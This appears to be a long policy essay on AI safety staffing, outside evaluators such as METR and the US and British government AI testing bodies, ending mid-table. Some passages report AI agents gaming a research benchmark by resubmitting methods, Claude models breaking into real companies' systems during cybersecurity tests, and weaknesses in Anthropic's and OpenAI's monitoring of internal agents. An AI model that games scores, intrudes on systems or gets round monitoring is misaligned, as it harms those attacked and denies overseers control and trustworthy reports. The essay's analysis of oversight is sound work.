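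By any count, the safety field is small compared with the labs. Judging by its pay bill for the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic has about 5,300 employees. If a third of them do research, Anthropic alone has about three times as many researchers as the whole technical safety field had in 2025.

AI safety research has plenty of beginners. Its fellowships expect 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish in 2026, and many programs accept fewer than 3% of applicants. MATS, one of the best-known fellowships, places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort, according to *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, an analysis of its admissions. With nearly one mentor per fellow, the number of experienced researchers limits how fast the field can train new ones.

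How many researchers the labs take from the rest of the field depends on where these fellows go next. A payroll study followed 42,000 AI researchers from job to job, but no comparable study exists for safety researchers, so the evidence comes from individual careers.

### Moves in both directions

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) assessed the risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that led to catastrophe. Four people wrote the report and two more reviewed it internally. At least five of the six had worked outside the labs. Samuel Bowman was a professor at New York University. Fabien Roger and Daniel Ziegler had been at Redwood Research and Evan Hubinger at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, both safety non-profits. Holden Karnofsky had helped run Open Philanthropy, long the field's largest funder.

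Six people are too few to generalize from, but they are senior, and non-profits would struggle to replace them with new fellows. OpenAI's safety division has since hired from outside the field, recruiting the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman.

Some researchers leave the labs to work outside them. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI before she founded METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models and reviews the labs' safety claims. Miles Brundage left OpenAI partly so that he could publish more freely. Former lab staff bring outside groups knowledge of how labs work that is hard to get otherwise, though it goes out of date quickly when labs release new models every few months.

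Outside groups have so far kept growing despite the labs' hiring, but they probably have fewer experienced people than they would have had without it. Some of the researchers the labs hired are doing work there that they could not have done elsewhere.

### Grants, fellowships and founders' shares

METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*. This is a lot of money for a research non-profit, but it would cover Anthropic's pay bill for less than four days, or employ 55 people for a year at Anthropic's average cost per employee.

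Most researchers outside the labs work with far less. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, gave 77 quick grants averaging about $650, or just over $50,000 in all, mostly to people on its courses who were doing technical research (Landes, 2026).

The labs pay for outside research too. Through its fellowship, Anthropic gives people from outside the company a project and supervises their work. Two of the studies of automated research discussed below came out of the fellowship. The fellows get experience that is hard to get elsewhere, while Anthropic has time to assess possible recruits and gains some influence over what the field works on.

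Much larger sums may be coming. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Anthropic's seven co-founders had each pledged to give away 80% of their equity. At the May valuation, each 1% of the company that they hold between them adds about $7.7 billion to the pledge, more than 100 times what METR raised. The founders could give the money to causes other than AI safety, such as malaria, and the amount depends on the share price.

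Money on that scale would also create a conflict of interest for the groups that check Anthropic. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists holding no equity in the company they evaluate among the requirements for such groups. A non-profit that depends on gifts of Anthropic shares could sell them the same day, but next year's gift would still depend on the share price. Founders could reduce the problem by selling early and giving the cash to a foundation they do not control.

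### Unreleased models, compute and a say in decisions

Researchers who choose to work inside the labs usually give access as their first reason. Chen and colleagues, for example, tested whether a weaker model could train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's training to make it behave well. Within about 60 hours, the weaker model had raised the early version's score on a behavioural audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Outside researchers could not have run this experiment because the early version never left the company.

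Researchers inside the labs also learn from real deployments. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, an Anthropic researcher describes working through arguments about nine ways the company's models might cause a catastrophe. People had been developing such arguments for more than two years, but a real deployment revealed constraints they had missed in the earlier exercises.

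Access to compute is a weaker reason for safety researchers to work inside a lab than it seems. Much good safety research uses small models, and some influential ideas came from groups with little hardware. In 2023, Redwood Research set out AI control, which means designing safeguards that should hold even if the model is trying to get round them. Anthropic now has AI control researchers who review suspicious behaviour by its own AI agents.

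Influence over decisions is the hardest benefit to verify. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that both OpenAI and Anthropic have reported slowing part of their training to improve safety. Safety staff may have argued for this, but the companies had also just had a series of public incidents in which their models misbehaved, and an outsider cannot tell how much each factor influenced the decisions.

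### Freedom to speak, and the race

Employees inside the labs can sometimes say what they know, although the usual complaint about working there is that they cannot. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, to ask the American government to back work on tools for deliberately pacing AI development. But a general appeal is much easier to sign than a specific complaint about one's own employer. Brundage and the economist Tom Cunningham, for example, made their criticisms of OpenAI as they left.

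Safety researchers outside the labs can speak publicly more freely than those inside. On 30 September 2026, METR's president testified to a Senate subcommittee about an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and about similar risks across the industry (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). METR had already published its own investigation of the incident. An OpenAI employee would have needed the company's permission to testify or to publish an investigation.

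Preparing for an outside review can help a lab find incidents it missed. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three cases in which Claude had broken into real companies' systems. The search missed some records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff came across them in August while gathering files to share with METR, and found a fourth break-in, from January. The company then searched roughly 481 million records and found no other case as serious. Staff might not have looked at the missed records if they had not been preparing files for METR.

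Another objection to working inside a lab is that safety research helps the lab go faster. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed it partly for safety reasons, and OpenAI later used it to turn a text predictor into ChatGPT. The experiment on Claude Opus 4.8 could have a similar effect. It needed only about 2,400 training examples, and if good behaviour takes that little data to train, a lab can release its next model sooner.

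The fix is a gain if the lab would have released the model anyway, but if the lab would have waited, the researcher has removed a reason to wait. The slowdowns at OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that unsolved safety problems sometimes delay a lab, so the objection has some merit. It also applies to researchers outside the labs, because a lab can use any method they publish.

### METR's October review of Anthropic

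Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers the models the company had on 15 July, including Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable model that only its staff could use. On misalignment, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to be good at causing harm unnoticed, that the bad tendencies it knows about should do little damage, and that severe hidden ones are very unlikely. It adds that monitoring and other safeguards would probably stop much of any remaining harm.

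Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on the safeguards or on the training meant to make the models behave.

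This is much weaker reassurance than it appears, because each new model is more capable than the last. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if it existed. When they published, the models in question were three months old.

Some of what they read is still secret. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledges that its monitoring misses some of the work agents do inside the company and that there are simple ways to switch it off. Automated filters pass about 50 cases a week to human reviewers. Anthropic described the specific weaknesses only in the private version, to keep them out of search engines and the text that future models learn from. This is a sensible precaution, but it means readers have to rely on METR's judgment. After seeing the withheld examples,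 METR thought the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, and readers can't check how much weaker.

Anthropic had the right to redact or veto the review. It did neither, and METR made only small changes after hearing its comments. Even an unused veto can matter, because when a company can block reviews, those that are published may be more favorable than those that are not. Company-funded medical trials similarly report more favorable results than other trials.

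### More access and more redaction

Two weeks later METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined in more depth how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This time METR saw extensive private data as well as the private report. It agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but also thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

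According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers cannot check most of the assessment's reasoning. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and it listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

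METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Other scientists could have helped most with this kind of evidence, by debating what it meant, so keeping it secret does more harm than withholding evidence that has a clear meaning.

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), it read the unredacted report and interviewed Anthropic staff. In March 2026, it saw five passages that Anthropic had withheld from the public and got answers to more than two dozen questions (METR, 2026).

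| METR's review | Subject | What METR saw | METR's view of the risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Full report, internal review, staff interviews | Agreed that it was very low |
| March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Five withheld passages, answers to questions | Very low but not negligible |
| October 2026 | Misalignment in the July 2026 models | Internal report only | Low, mainly because of limited capability |
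| November 2026 | AI speeding up AI research | Private report and extensive private data | Low, but a warning threshold may have been crossed |

The studies cover different subjects, so the last column does not track a single risk over time. Still, METR's conclusions have become less reassuring in a year, and the study for which it had the most access has the least publicly available evidence.

Cotra, who works at METR, wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they can. Outside scientists could then form their own views and judge whether an evaluator had done its job well or been too friendly to the lab. She thinks these scientists would strike a different balance between safety and speed, because a catastrophe would harm them too and they have much less to gain from going fast. The November redactions are a setback for that idea, even though METR followed its own rules about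 disclosing them.

### Evaluators in the lab's offices

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access much like an employee's. The team has six members, about one for every 880 Anthropic employees. They now have company equipment, desks and many of Anthropic's internal tools, though Anthropic can still require some redactions (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

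A month before the announcement, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it was not, because METR had too few staff and Anthropic could take away any authority it had. He also doubted METR's independence, quoting its own statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it shares a research centre with some of them. He pointed out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside.

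The field is so small that social ties are hard to avoid. Karnofsky, for example, is married to Anthropic's co-founder Daniela Amodei. METR's language about the August report did not suggest favouritism, but ties like these are more likely to influence which questions an evaluator doesn't ask, and a published review shows little sign of that.

Gyges's argument about authority is stronger. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors have legal authority. METR can publish criticism, but it cannot demand documents or stop a release, and Anthropic could end the arrangement. Hiring more evaluators would not change this. METR staff have said that the labs' willingness to share information limits them more than the size of their staff does.

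OpenAI's version is narrower. On 16 November it signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of partners but says the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

Even limited access can help outside researchers find problems. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to watch its internal agents, and found several new weaknesses. But an evaluator that holds several labs' secrets is also a target for attackers, which gives labs a reason, or an excuse, to share less. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

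### When AI agents do the research

Safety research might not need more people if AI agents can do some of the work. Chen and colleagues tried this on ten model failures that existing tests can measure, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a way to train the failure out of a small open model, tried it for half an hour on one chip and got a score. It could then read the other agents' results and try again.

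The best methods worked on all ten failures, including on a test the agents had never seen, and carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 safety researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience proposed 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

The comparison is biased towards the agents because the researchers had up to eight hours each and could not test or revise their ideas, while the agents' score is the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have been lucky. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems. It is harder to explain away their finding that agents given a researcher's idea as a starting point did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

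Agents also cheated in 2.4% of attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to try for a higher score by chance. A monitor was able to catch these cases because the rules and scores were clear.

Much safety research has no such score. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell a good research proposal from a poor one. Claude wrote the proposals, and safety researchers rated them and discussed their disagreements in pairs. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals on which the researchers felt confident and gave clearly different scores. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the proposal the researchers preferred 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would do so 77% of the time.

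A score of 60% on 92 pairs is about 55 right answers, compared with 46 expected from random guessing. The margin of error is about ten percentage points, so even the best model may have had little skill at the task. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

The human figure also needs caution, because the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time before they discussed the proposals. Discussion and the removal of less clear cases raised this to 77%. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which led to better research. The test therefore shows that models do not share experienced researchers' taste, which is a good reason to doubt their choices but does not prove that they choose badly.

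*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains why poor judgement could be dangerous even if no model tries to deceive anyone. A company might use agents to produce the research showing that its next model is safe. If the research contains mistakes that neither people nor agents can spot, the company will release the model with false confidence. Producing more research makes this worse, because the number of people able to check it stays the same.

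The number of researchers now matters much less for problems that people already know how to measure. Chen and colleagues estimated that an agent costs about $4 an hour, while they paid their human researchers $150. People still have to notice new kinds of failure, build tests for them and decide whether to believe the results. That takes experience, so a non-profit that loses a senior researcher to a lab can't make up the loss with agents, although it may need fewer junior staff.

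### What a small group can afford

Five agents working for 48 hours at $4 an hour each cost $960. Trying 150 methods for half an hour each, on a chip that rents for an illustrative $3 an hour, adds $225. The total is just under $1,200, about what Chen and colleagues would have paid one researcher for eight hours. An average BlueDot grant would cover roughly half of that total, which excludes the cost of scoring the results. The code and the tests are public.

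Costs rise with the size of the model. Chen and colleagues also ran 12 agents for a week on an open model with 72 billion parameters, roughly ten to thirty-five times the size of the models in the main experiment. The agents alone would have cost about $8,000, and training a model of that size needs far more computing power. A small non-profit might be able to afford one such project but not a series.

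Small groups also rent their AI agents from the companies they hope to check. A lab can give its own staff a stronger model before anyone else has it, and it decides how outsiders may use the models it sells. Open models reduce this dependence, though the best are some months behind the best closed models.

A research grant would not have bought access to the early version of Claude Opus 4.8 or to the monitoring weaknesses that Anthropic kept out of its public report. A group without a lab agreement can do more by finding failures in released models and writing tests that anyone can run, since agents have nothing to work on until a test exists. This work may also get more expensive. Chen and colleagues warn that some of the harder failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, and each attempt at a fix would then need many long runs instead of half an hour on one chip.

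## The US government's AI testing centre

The US government's AI testing centre is a small office in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that works on measurement and technical standards. Labs give it access that few outside researchers get. NIST says the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations of AI models by May 2026, including some unreleased models. Developers often weaken or remove a model's safeguards before handing it over, so that testers can measure what the model could do for someone who bypassed them.

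### Three names in three years

The Commerce Department created the office in November 2023, on President Biden's instructions, as the US AI Safety Institute. Its leaders included Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI (Commerce Department, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*). In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic became the first companies to sign testing agreements with the institute.

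*A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain* (Frazier, 2025) reports that in February 2025 President Trump's administration planned to dismiss 497 NIST employees, about 15% of the roughly 3,400 staff reported by Fortune (2025). The plan covered probationary employees, who have usually been in their jobs for less than a year or two and have little protection against dismissal. The AI Safety Institute was among the targets, according to Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025). An office only 15 months old has few non-probationary employees, so even a rule unrelated to AI would have hit the institute unusually hard.

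The institute survived, although it is unclear how many of its staff lost their jobs. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST (2025) described it as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and joint research. Testing continued despite the change of tone. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI also signed agreements, and the centre said it had renegotiated its two earlier ones, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

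NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, updated on 30 September 2026, calls the centre by its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and writes "SI" where it used to write "AI". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. The centre's work has changed less. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists voluntary agreements with developers, tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and checks for hidden backdoors in foreign models. The centre also has to resist foreign regulation that would burden American technology, which is awkward to combine with testing American companies' products.

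The centre is publishing fewer reports. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says the administration stopped it from publishing its model assessments in June 2026. Congress began asking why in August. The centre still publishes some research, although the Associated Press says it has stopped. NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on the centre's draft guidance for measuring how much AI helps people with a task, and the centre's pages cover two Chinese models released since mid-June. The halt may therefore apply mainly to American models, which are the ones most Americans use.

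### Money, staff and legal footing

The Commerce Department created the centre and could close it. No law establishes it or sets out its duties. The labs take part voluntarily, and neither they nor other parts of the government have to act on its findings.

Congress gave the centre up to $10 million for the 2026 financial year, which ended in September. Transformer estimates that the centre had about $15 million for the year, because it also has a $10 million federal technology fund loan spread over two years. The Associated Press says the British equivalent has about eight times as much money, while Transformer says almost six times. The ratios differ mostly because only Transformer counts the loan, and both imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million.

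In June 2026 the House science committee unanimously approved a bill that would establish the centre in law, with $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that sum "insufficient". He proposed an amendment for $100 million but withdrew it, saying nobody yet knew the right figure. Transformer attributes the lower sum to a House rule that stops such bills from exceeding a ceiling set by another committee.

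The table shows how many people the centre could employ if it spent each sum entirely on staff. The calculation uses an assumed cost of $300,000 a year per employee, including benefits, office space and equipment.

| Source of money | Millions of dollars a year | Staff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2026 appropriation | 10 | 33 |
| Appropriation and loan | 15 | 50 |
| House committee's bill | 20 | 67 |
| Withdrawn amendment | 100 | 333 |

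The centre probably has fewer than 50 staff in 2026, since it also pays for computing and contractors. It has six teams, which cover agent security, real-world use, chemistry and biology, cyberattacks, general capabilities and partnerships. According to NIST's careers page, none of them is hiring. The page was dated the last day of the financial year, so managers may have been waiting for a new budget.

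A law would make the centre harder to close and might make its jobs more attractive, but it would not by itself stop an administration from replacing the director.

### The removal of Collin Burns

Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, directed the centre for four days in April 2026.

Accounts of Burns's removal differ. A Commerce Department official told Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, that the department had decided to move in a different direction while Burns was still going through the hiring formalities. Transformer reports that the White House stepped in, partly out of antipathy towards Anthropic. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, citing The Washington Post, says the White House acted after realizing that Burns had worked at Anthropic. Only the last two accounts explain why the department changed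 its mind within days of choosing him.

The government would not let a former Anthropic employee run the office that tests powerful AI models. Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and the Pentagon's head, Pete Hegseth, had declared the company a risk to the military supply chain. Yet the National Security Agency (NSA) was reportedly using Anthropic's most powerful model, Mythos Preview, at the time.

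The decision reflects a reasonable worry that a director might go easy on former colleagues, or own shares that would lose value after a bad test result. Usually, the person deals with such conflicts by selling the shares and leaving decisions about the old employer to someone else. Christiano had worked at OpenAI and was a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust until he joined the institute in 2024. He was still its head of AI safety in July 2026. Lab experience therefore did not disqualify people from working at the centre, and the objection to Burns looks political.

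That makes the problem harder for the next candidate. Almost everyone who has studied the most capable models before release has worked for one of a few companies. If a dispute with one company can end a career in government, a researcher at any of them has to guess which companies will be out of favour with the government next year.

Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. He resigned in July after about three months. The administration gave no reason, according to NDTV's *US AI Safety Agency Head Chris Fall Resigns After Three Months*. Since then, NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has also run the centre.

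Control of the centre has moved towards the White House. In April Lutnick invited two White House officials, the science adviser Michael Kratsios and the cyber director Sean Cairncross, to help manage it. By October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to work under them, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). In late November the intelligence chief, Jay Clayton, was due to take over the cyber office temporarily, according to DiMolfetta's *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office* (2026). Clayton was already coordinating the government's AI policy.

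A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had made the move necessary. The move could bring the centre more influence and money. Critics fear that officials will soften or withhold findings that embarrass the industry, and outsiders would struggle to detect this with fewer published reports.

### A federal salary against a lab's

Most federal salaries, including those at NIST, are capped at about $197,000 a year. Agencies can ask for permission to pay up to about $253,000 in posts they consider critical. Anthropic's pay bill averages $107,000 per employee per month, which exceeds the ordinary annual cap in less than two months. That average includes senior executives, but also many people who do no research.

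The gap is much smaller for an ordinary AI researcher. The federal pay ceiling is about $140,000 in 2015 dollars. In Akcigit and colleagues' payroll data, male AI researchers in industry averaged $158,000 in the decade to 2021, while the best-paid tenth of industry researchers made at least $517,000 in 2021. So a typical researcher would give up about a tenth of their pay to work at the ceiling, and an outstanding one would give up nearly three-quarters. The gap has surely widened since, even for researchers who don't get star offers.

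Owning shares in a lab adds to the cost of moving to the centre. A federal official generally can't work on a matter that affects their own investments, so a tester who owns part of a lab has to sell their stake. That is difficult while the company is private, and expensive if its value is rising quickly. The stock market listings should make selling easier, since former employees will be able to sell on any trading day once the initial restrictions end. Federal ethics rules can also let officials who must sell put off the tax on their gains.

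### Why the centre is short of experts

The evidence is clearest for political decisions, which removed Burns and put the institute's newest staff at risk in 2025. Such decisions can also discourage people from applying. Frazier warned at the time that experts considering joining the government might have second thoughts about job security.

Frazier described the staff facing planned layoffs as 500 AI experts and compared them with the 205 people who earned AI doctorates in 2022. That exaggerates the loss of AI expertise, because NIST's probationary employees also included specialists in semiconductor manufacturing and many other fields.

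The centre's shortage of money is nearly as well documented. With $15 million, it could not employ many more people even if they accepted ordinary federal pay. In September all six teams had stopped hiring, so labs could not have been outbidding the centre for new staff at that point.

Higher pay at private labs probably makes it harder for the centre to keep staff than the known departures suggest. Lynne Parker, who worked on AI policy in the first Trump administration, has said that much higher wages draw many experts to private labs. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025 and later joined Anthropic, but she left just as a new administration was turning against the institute's mission, so pay may not have been her reason. The Associated Press mentions other departures without saying where those people went. If Congress gave the centre $100 million, pay would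 quickly become a bigger obstacle because the centre would be competing for dozens of specialists at once.

There is little direct evidence that the centre has lost people because of slow hiring. Federal agencies take about 100 days on average to fill a job, and a security clearance can add months, which is a long wait for someone who already has an offer from a lab. Still, the government can hire quickly when its leaders make it a priority. The Biden White House reported 250 AI hires across the government by October 2024 and planned more than 500 in the year to September 2025.

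### What the testers can influence

In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Mythos and Fable, its most advanced models. The centre seems to have tested the technology days earlier, but Transformer found that its work had little influence on the decision, which resulted from a struggle among White House officials, cabinet members and business leaders.

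The centre mattered more once the models were offline. Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to show that it had already solved the problems. A US official told Axios that the centre and the NSA disagreed with the company, which had to make further fixes before the models returned on 1 July (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026). Without its own testers, the government would have had to take Anthropic's word or keep the models offline indefinitely.

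The British institute appears to have found more vulnerabilities than the American centre. Anthropic's safety documents for Mythos and Fable, and OpenAI's for GPT-5.6, list vulnerabilities found by British testers but none found by the centre. This may understate the centre's work, since it can report problems privately to a developer or to the security agencies.

### How many people new duties would need

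The centre already has seventeen assignments from Trump's AI Action Plan, about one for every three employees. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) explains that an executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The centre has a part in testing these models, which is likely to add to its workload.

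Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three much broader proposals in Congress, none of which has become law. They would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. The third proposal is Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act.

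Such rules need staff to carry them out. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a testing requirement binds "in proportion to CAISI's capacity". A rough estimate of the staff needed can start from five labs each releasing four major models a year.

- **Testing before release.** Twelve testers spend six weeks on each model, including preparation and the report. They work 46 weeks a year and need a third of that time to develop new tests.
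- **Evaluators inside companies.** Each lab gets six, the size of METR's team at Anthropic. Another ten allow for rotation and absences.
- **Approval and enforcement.** Three people spend ten weeks reviewing each application. Fifteen more write the rules, and another fifteen investigate incidents and violations.

The first duty takes 1,440 weeks of work (20 models × 12 testers × 6 weeks). Each tester has about 31 weeks a year for it, so the centre needs 47 testers. The table adds a quarter to every figure for managers, lawyers and security staff, and again uses $300,000 per employee.

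| Duty | Specialists | With support staff | Millions of dollars a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Testing before release | 47 | 59 | 18 |
| Evaluators inside companies | 40 | 50 | 15 |
| Approval and enforcement | 43 | 54 | 16 |
| Total | 130 | 163 | 49 |

The House committee's $20 million would barely cover the first duty, leaving almost nothing for computing. The withdrawn $100 million would cover all three. If each lab released eight models a year, the total would rise to about 240 people and $71 million.

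The number of testers per model is the weakest assumption. The centre has run about 20 evaluations a year since 2024 with a much smaller staff, though many may have been narrower than a test that decides whether a product can be sold. AI agents could do more of the routine work. Approval and enforcement might need far more people than estimated here if companies often went to court.

Hiring 130 specialists could be harder than securing $49 million. That is more than a fifth of the roughly 600 people who worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025. Some would come from cybersecurity and biology, but the government could easily hire staff away from the non-profits that now check the labs.

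### Higher pay for a few specialists

Congress lets bank regulators and the Securities and Exchange Commission set salaries outside the ordinary federal pay scale because they compete with finance for staff. It could do the same for AI testers. Britain already pays its AI testers more than most civil servants. Raising the pay of 130 specialists from $197,000 to $400,000 would cost about $26 million a year, for a total of around $75 million.

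That would still be less than a third of Anthropic's average cost per employee. The centre doesn't need to match that figure, because some people will accept less money for public service or early access to several labs' models, but fewer will do so when the difference is a million dollars a year. The House bill limits how many "critical technical experts" the centre may hire. Obernolte proposed removing the limit, then withdrew that amendment too.

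### Borrowing staff

Short-term secondments are quicker to arrange. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* lists guest research posts and collaborations with non-profits as well as ordinary jobs. Federal law also lets agencies borrow staff from universities and many non-profits for up to two years, extendable to four, while the home institution keeps paying them. A professor could therefore take part without giving up a university post.

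The drawback is that someone outside the government may be paying a government tester. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes how Jason Matheny, a senior adviser in the Biden White House, used a little-known law to hire staff with ties to a non-profit funded by a major Anthropic investor. The staff later supported policies that Anthropic also favoured. This doesn't prove that the money influenced the staff, but the arrangement left the policies open to attack.

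Borrowing staff directly from a lab would be worse. An OpenAI employee's shares could also gain if Anthropic failed a test, so keeping the employee away from tests of OpenAI's models wouldn't be enough. About five labs compete for the same customers, so the employee would have a conflict of interest in almost any test. The employee would also see rivals' unreleased models and then return to OpenAI. Academics without lab shares or consulting contracts are much better suited to secondments, even though universities are losing people too.

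### A reserve for emergencies

In June the government needed a lot of expertise for three weeks and relied partly on engineers from the company under review. A reserve of part-time experts could supply some of that expertise from outside the company. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence proposed a civilian digital reserve whose members would work for the government at least 38 days a year. Under existing rules, agencies can also appoint temporary experts for up to 130 days in a year.

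Reservists would need security clearances, signed confidentiality agreements and practice with the centre's tools before an emergency. Paying 50 people $1,000 each a day for ten days of training a year would cost $500,000, about as much as two full-time employees. The centre would have to check their investments every year and leave out anyone with an interest in the company concerned.

A reserve can't do routine testing, and its members' knowledge would go out of date unless their ordinary jobs involved current models. Many of those jobs are at the labs. The reserve would be strongest in subjects such as network security and virology, where good experts also work in hospitals, universities and security firms.

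### Paying outside evaluators

Companies are already helping the centre. In October 2026 Scale AI published DualChem, a test of how dangerous a model's knowledge of chemistry might be and the first benchmark from its partnership with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Scale has experience building such tests, but Meta, which runs its own frontier lab, bought almost half of the company in 2025. The centre should therefore have independent chemists check the questions before it relies on them.

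The first version of the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would have required independent audits of large developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Andrew Freedman, who heads the AI policy group Fathom, told Capitol Releases that a "competitive market of independent verifiers" would keep up with the technology better than fixed rules. But competition could also lower standards, because a lab that chooses and pays its own auditor may pick a lenient one. The government would do better to assign auditors and pay them from a fee on all the labs.

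The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that government testers could be faster and more independent than a new private testing industry, since there are only about five frontier labs. Contracts make sense for specialized jobs that come up a few times a year. But the outside firms would recruit from the same small group of experts, and the centre would still need enough experts of its own to write the contracts and recognize a bad test.

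## Britain's AI Security Institute and the European AI Office

Britain's AI Security Institute and the European AI Office are also public bodies that examine frontier models. The institute can pay more than the ordinary civil service and skip its usual hiring process, but it can't force a lab to hand over a model. The AI Office can demand access to models and seek fines, but it has to hire under the European Commission's ordinary staff rules.

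### A start-up inside the British government

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, announced the institute in November 2023 at an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The idea came out of a meeting earlier that year with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article in The Star. The institute was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. A minister told Parliament that the new name better reflected the team's work on risks such as chemical weapons and cyberattacks (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

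The AI Security Institute puts its funding at £66 million a year, or about $88 million. The £360 million figure in The New York Times probably covers several years. The institute has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion, so its researchers can run large experiments without renting chips at market prices. Its grant programme for outside research on making AI behave as intended has awarded more than £27 million to over 60 teams, according to the institute's June 2026 job advert, *Chief Research Officer*.

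The same advert says the institute has more than 100 technical staff. The New York Times reports roughly 100 employees in total, but the Cooperative AI Foundation's *CAIF Appoints First CEO* says the institute grew "from dozens to hundreds of staff". The newspaper may have counted only technical staff.

### What the institute can pay

These salaries come from AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team*, an advert for researchers that closed in September 2026.

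| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
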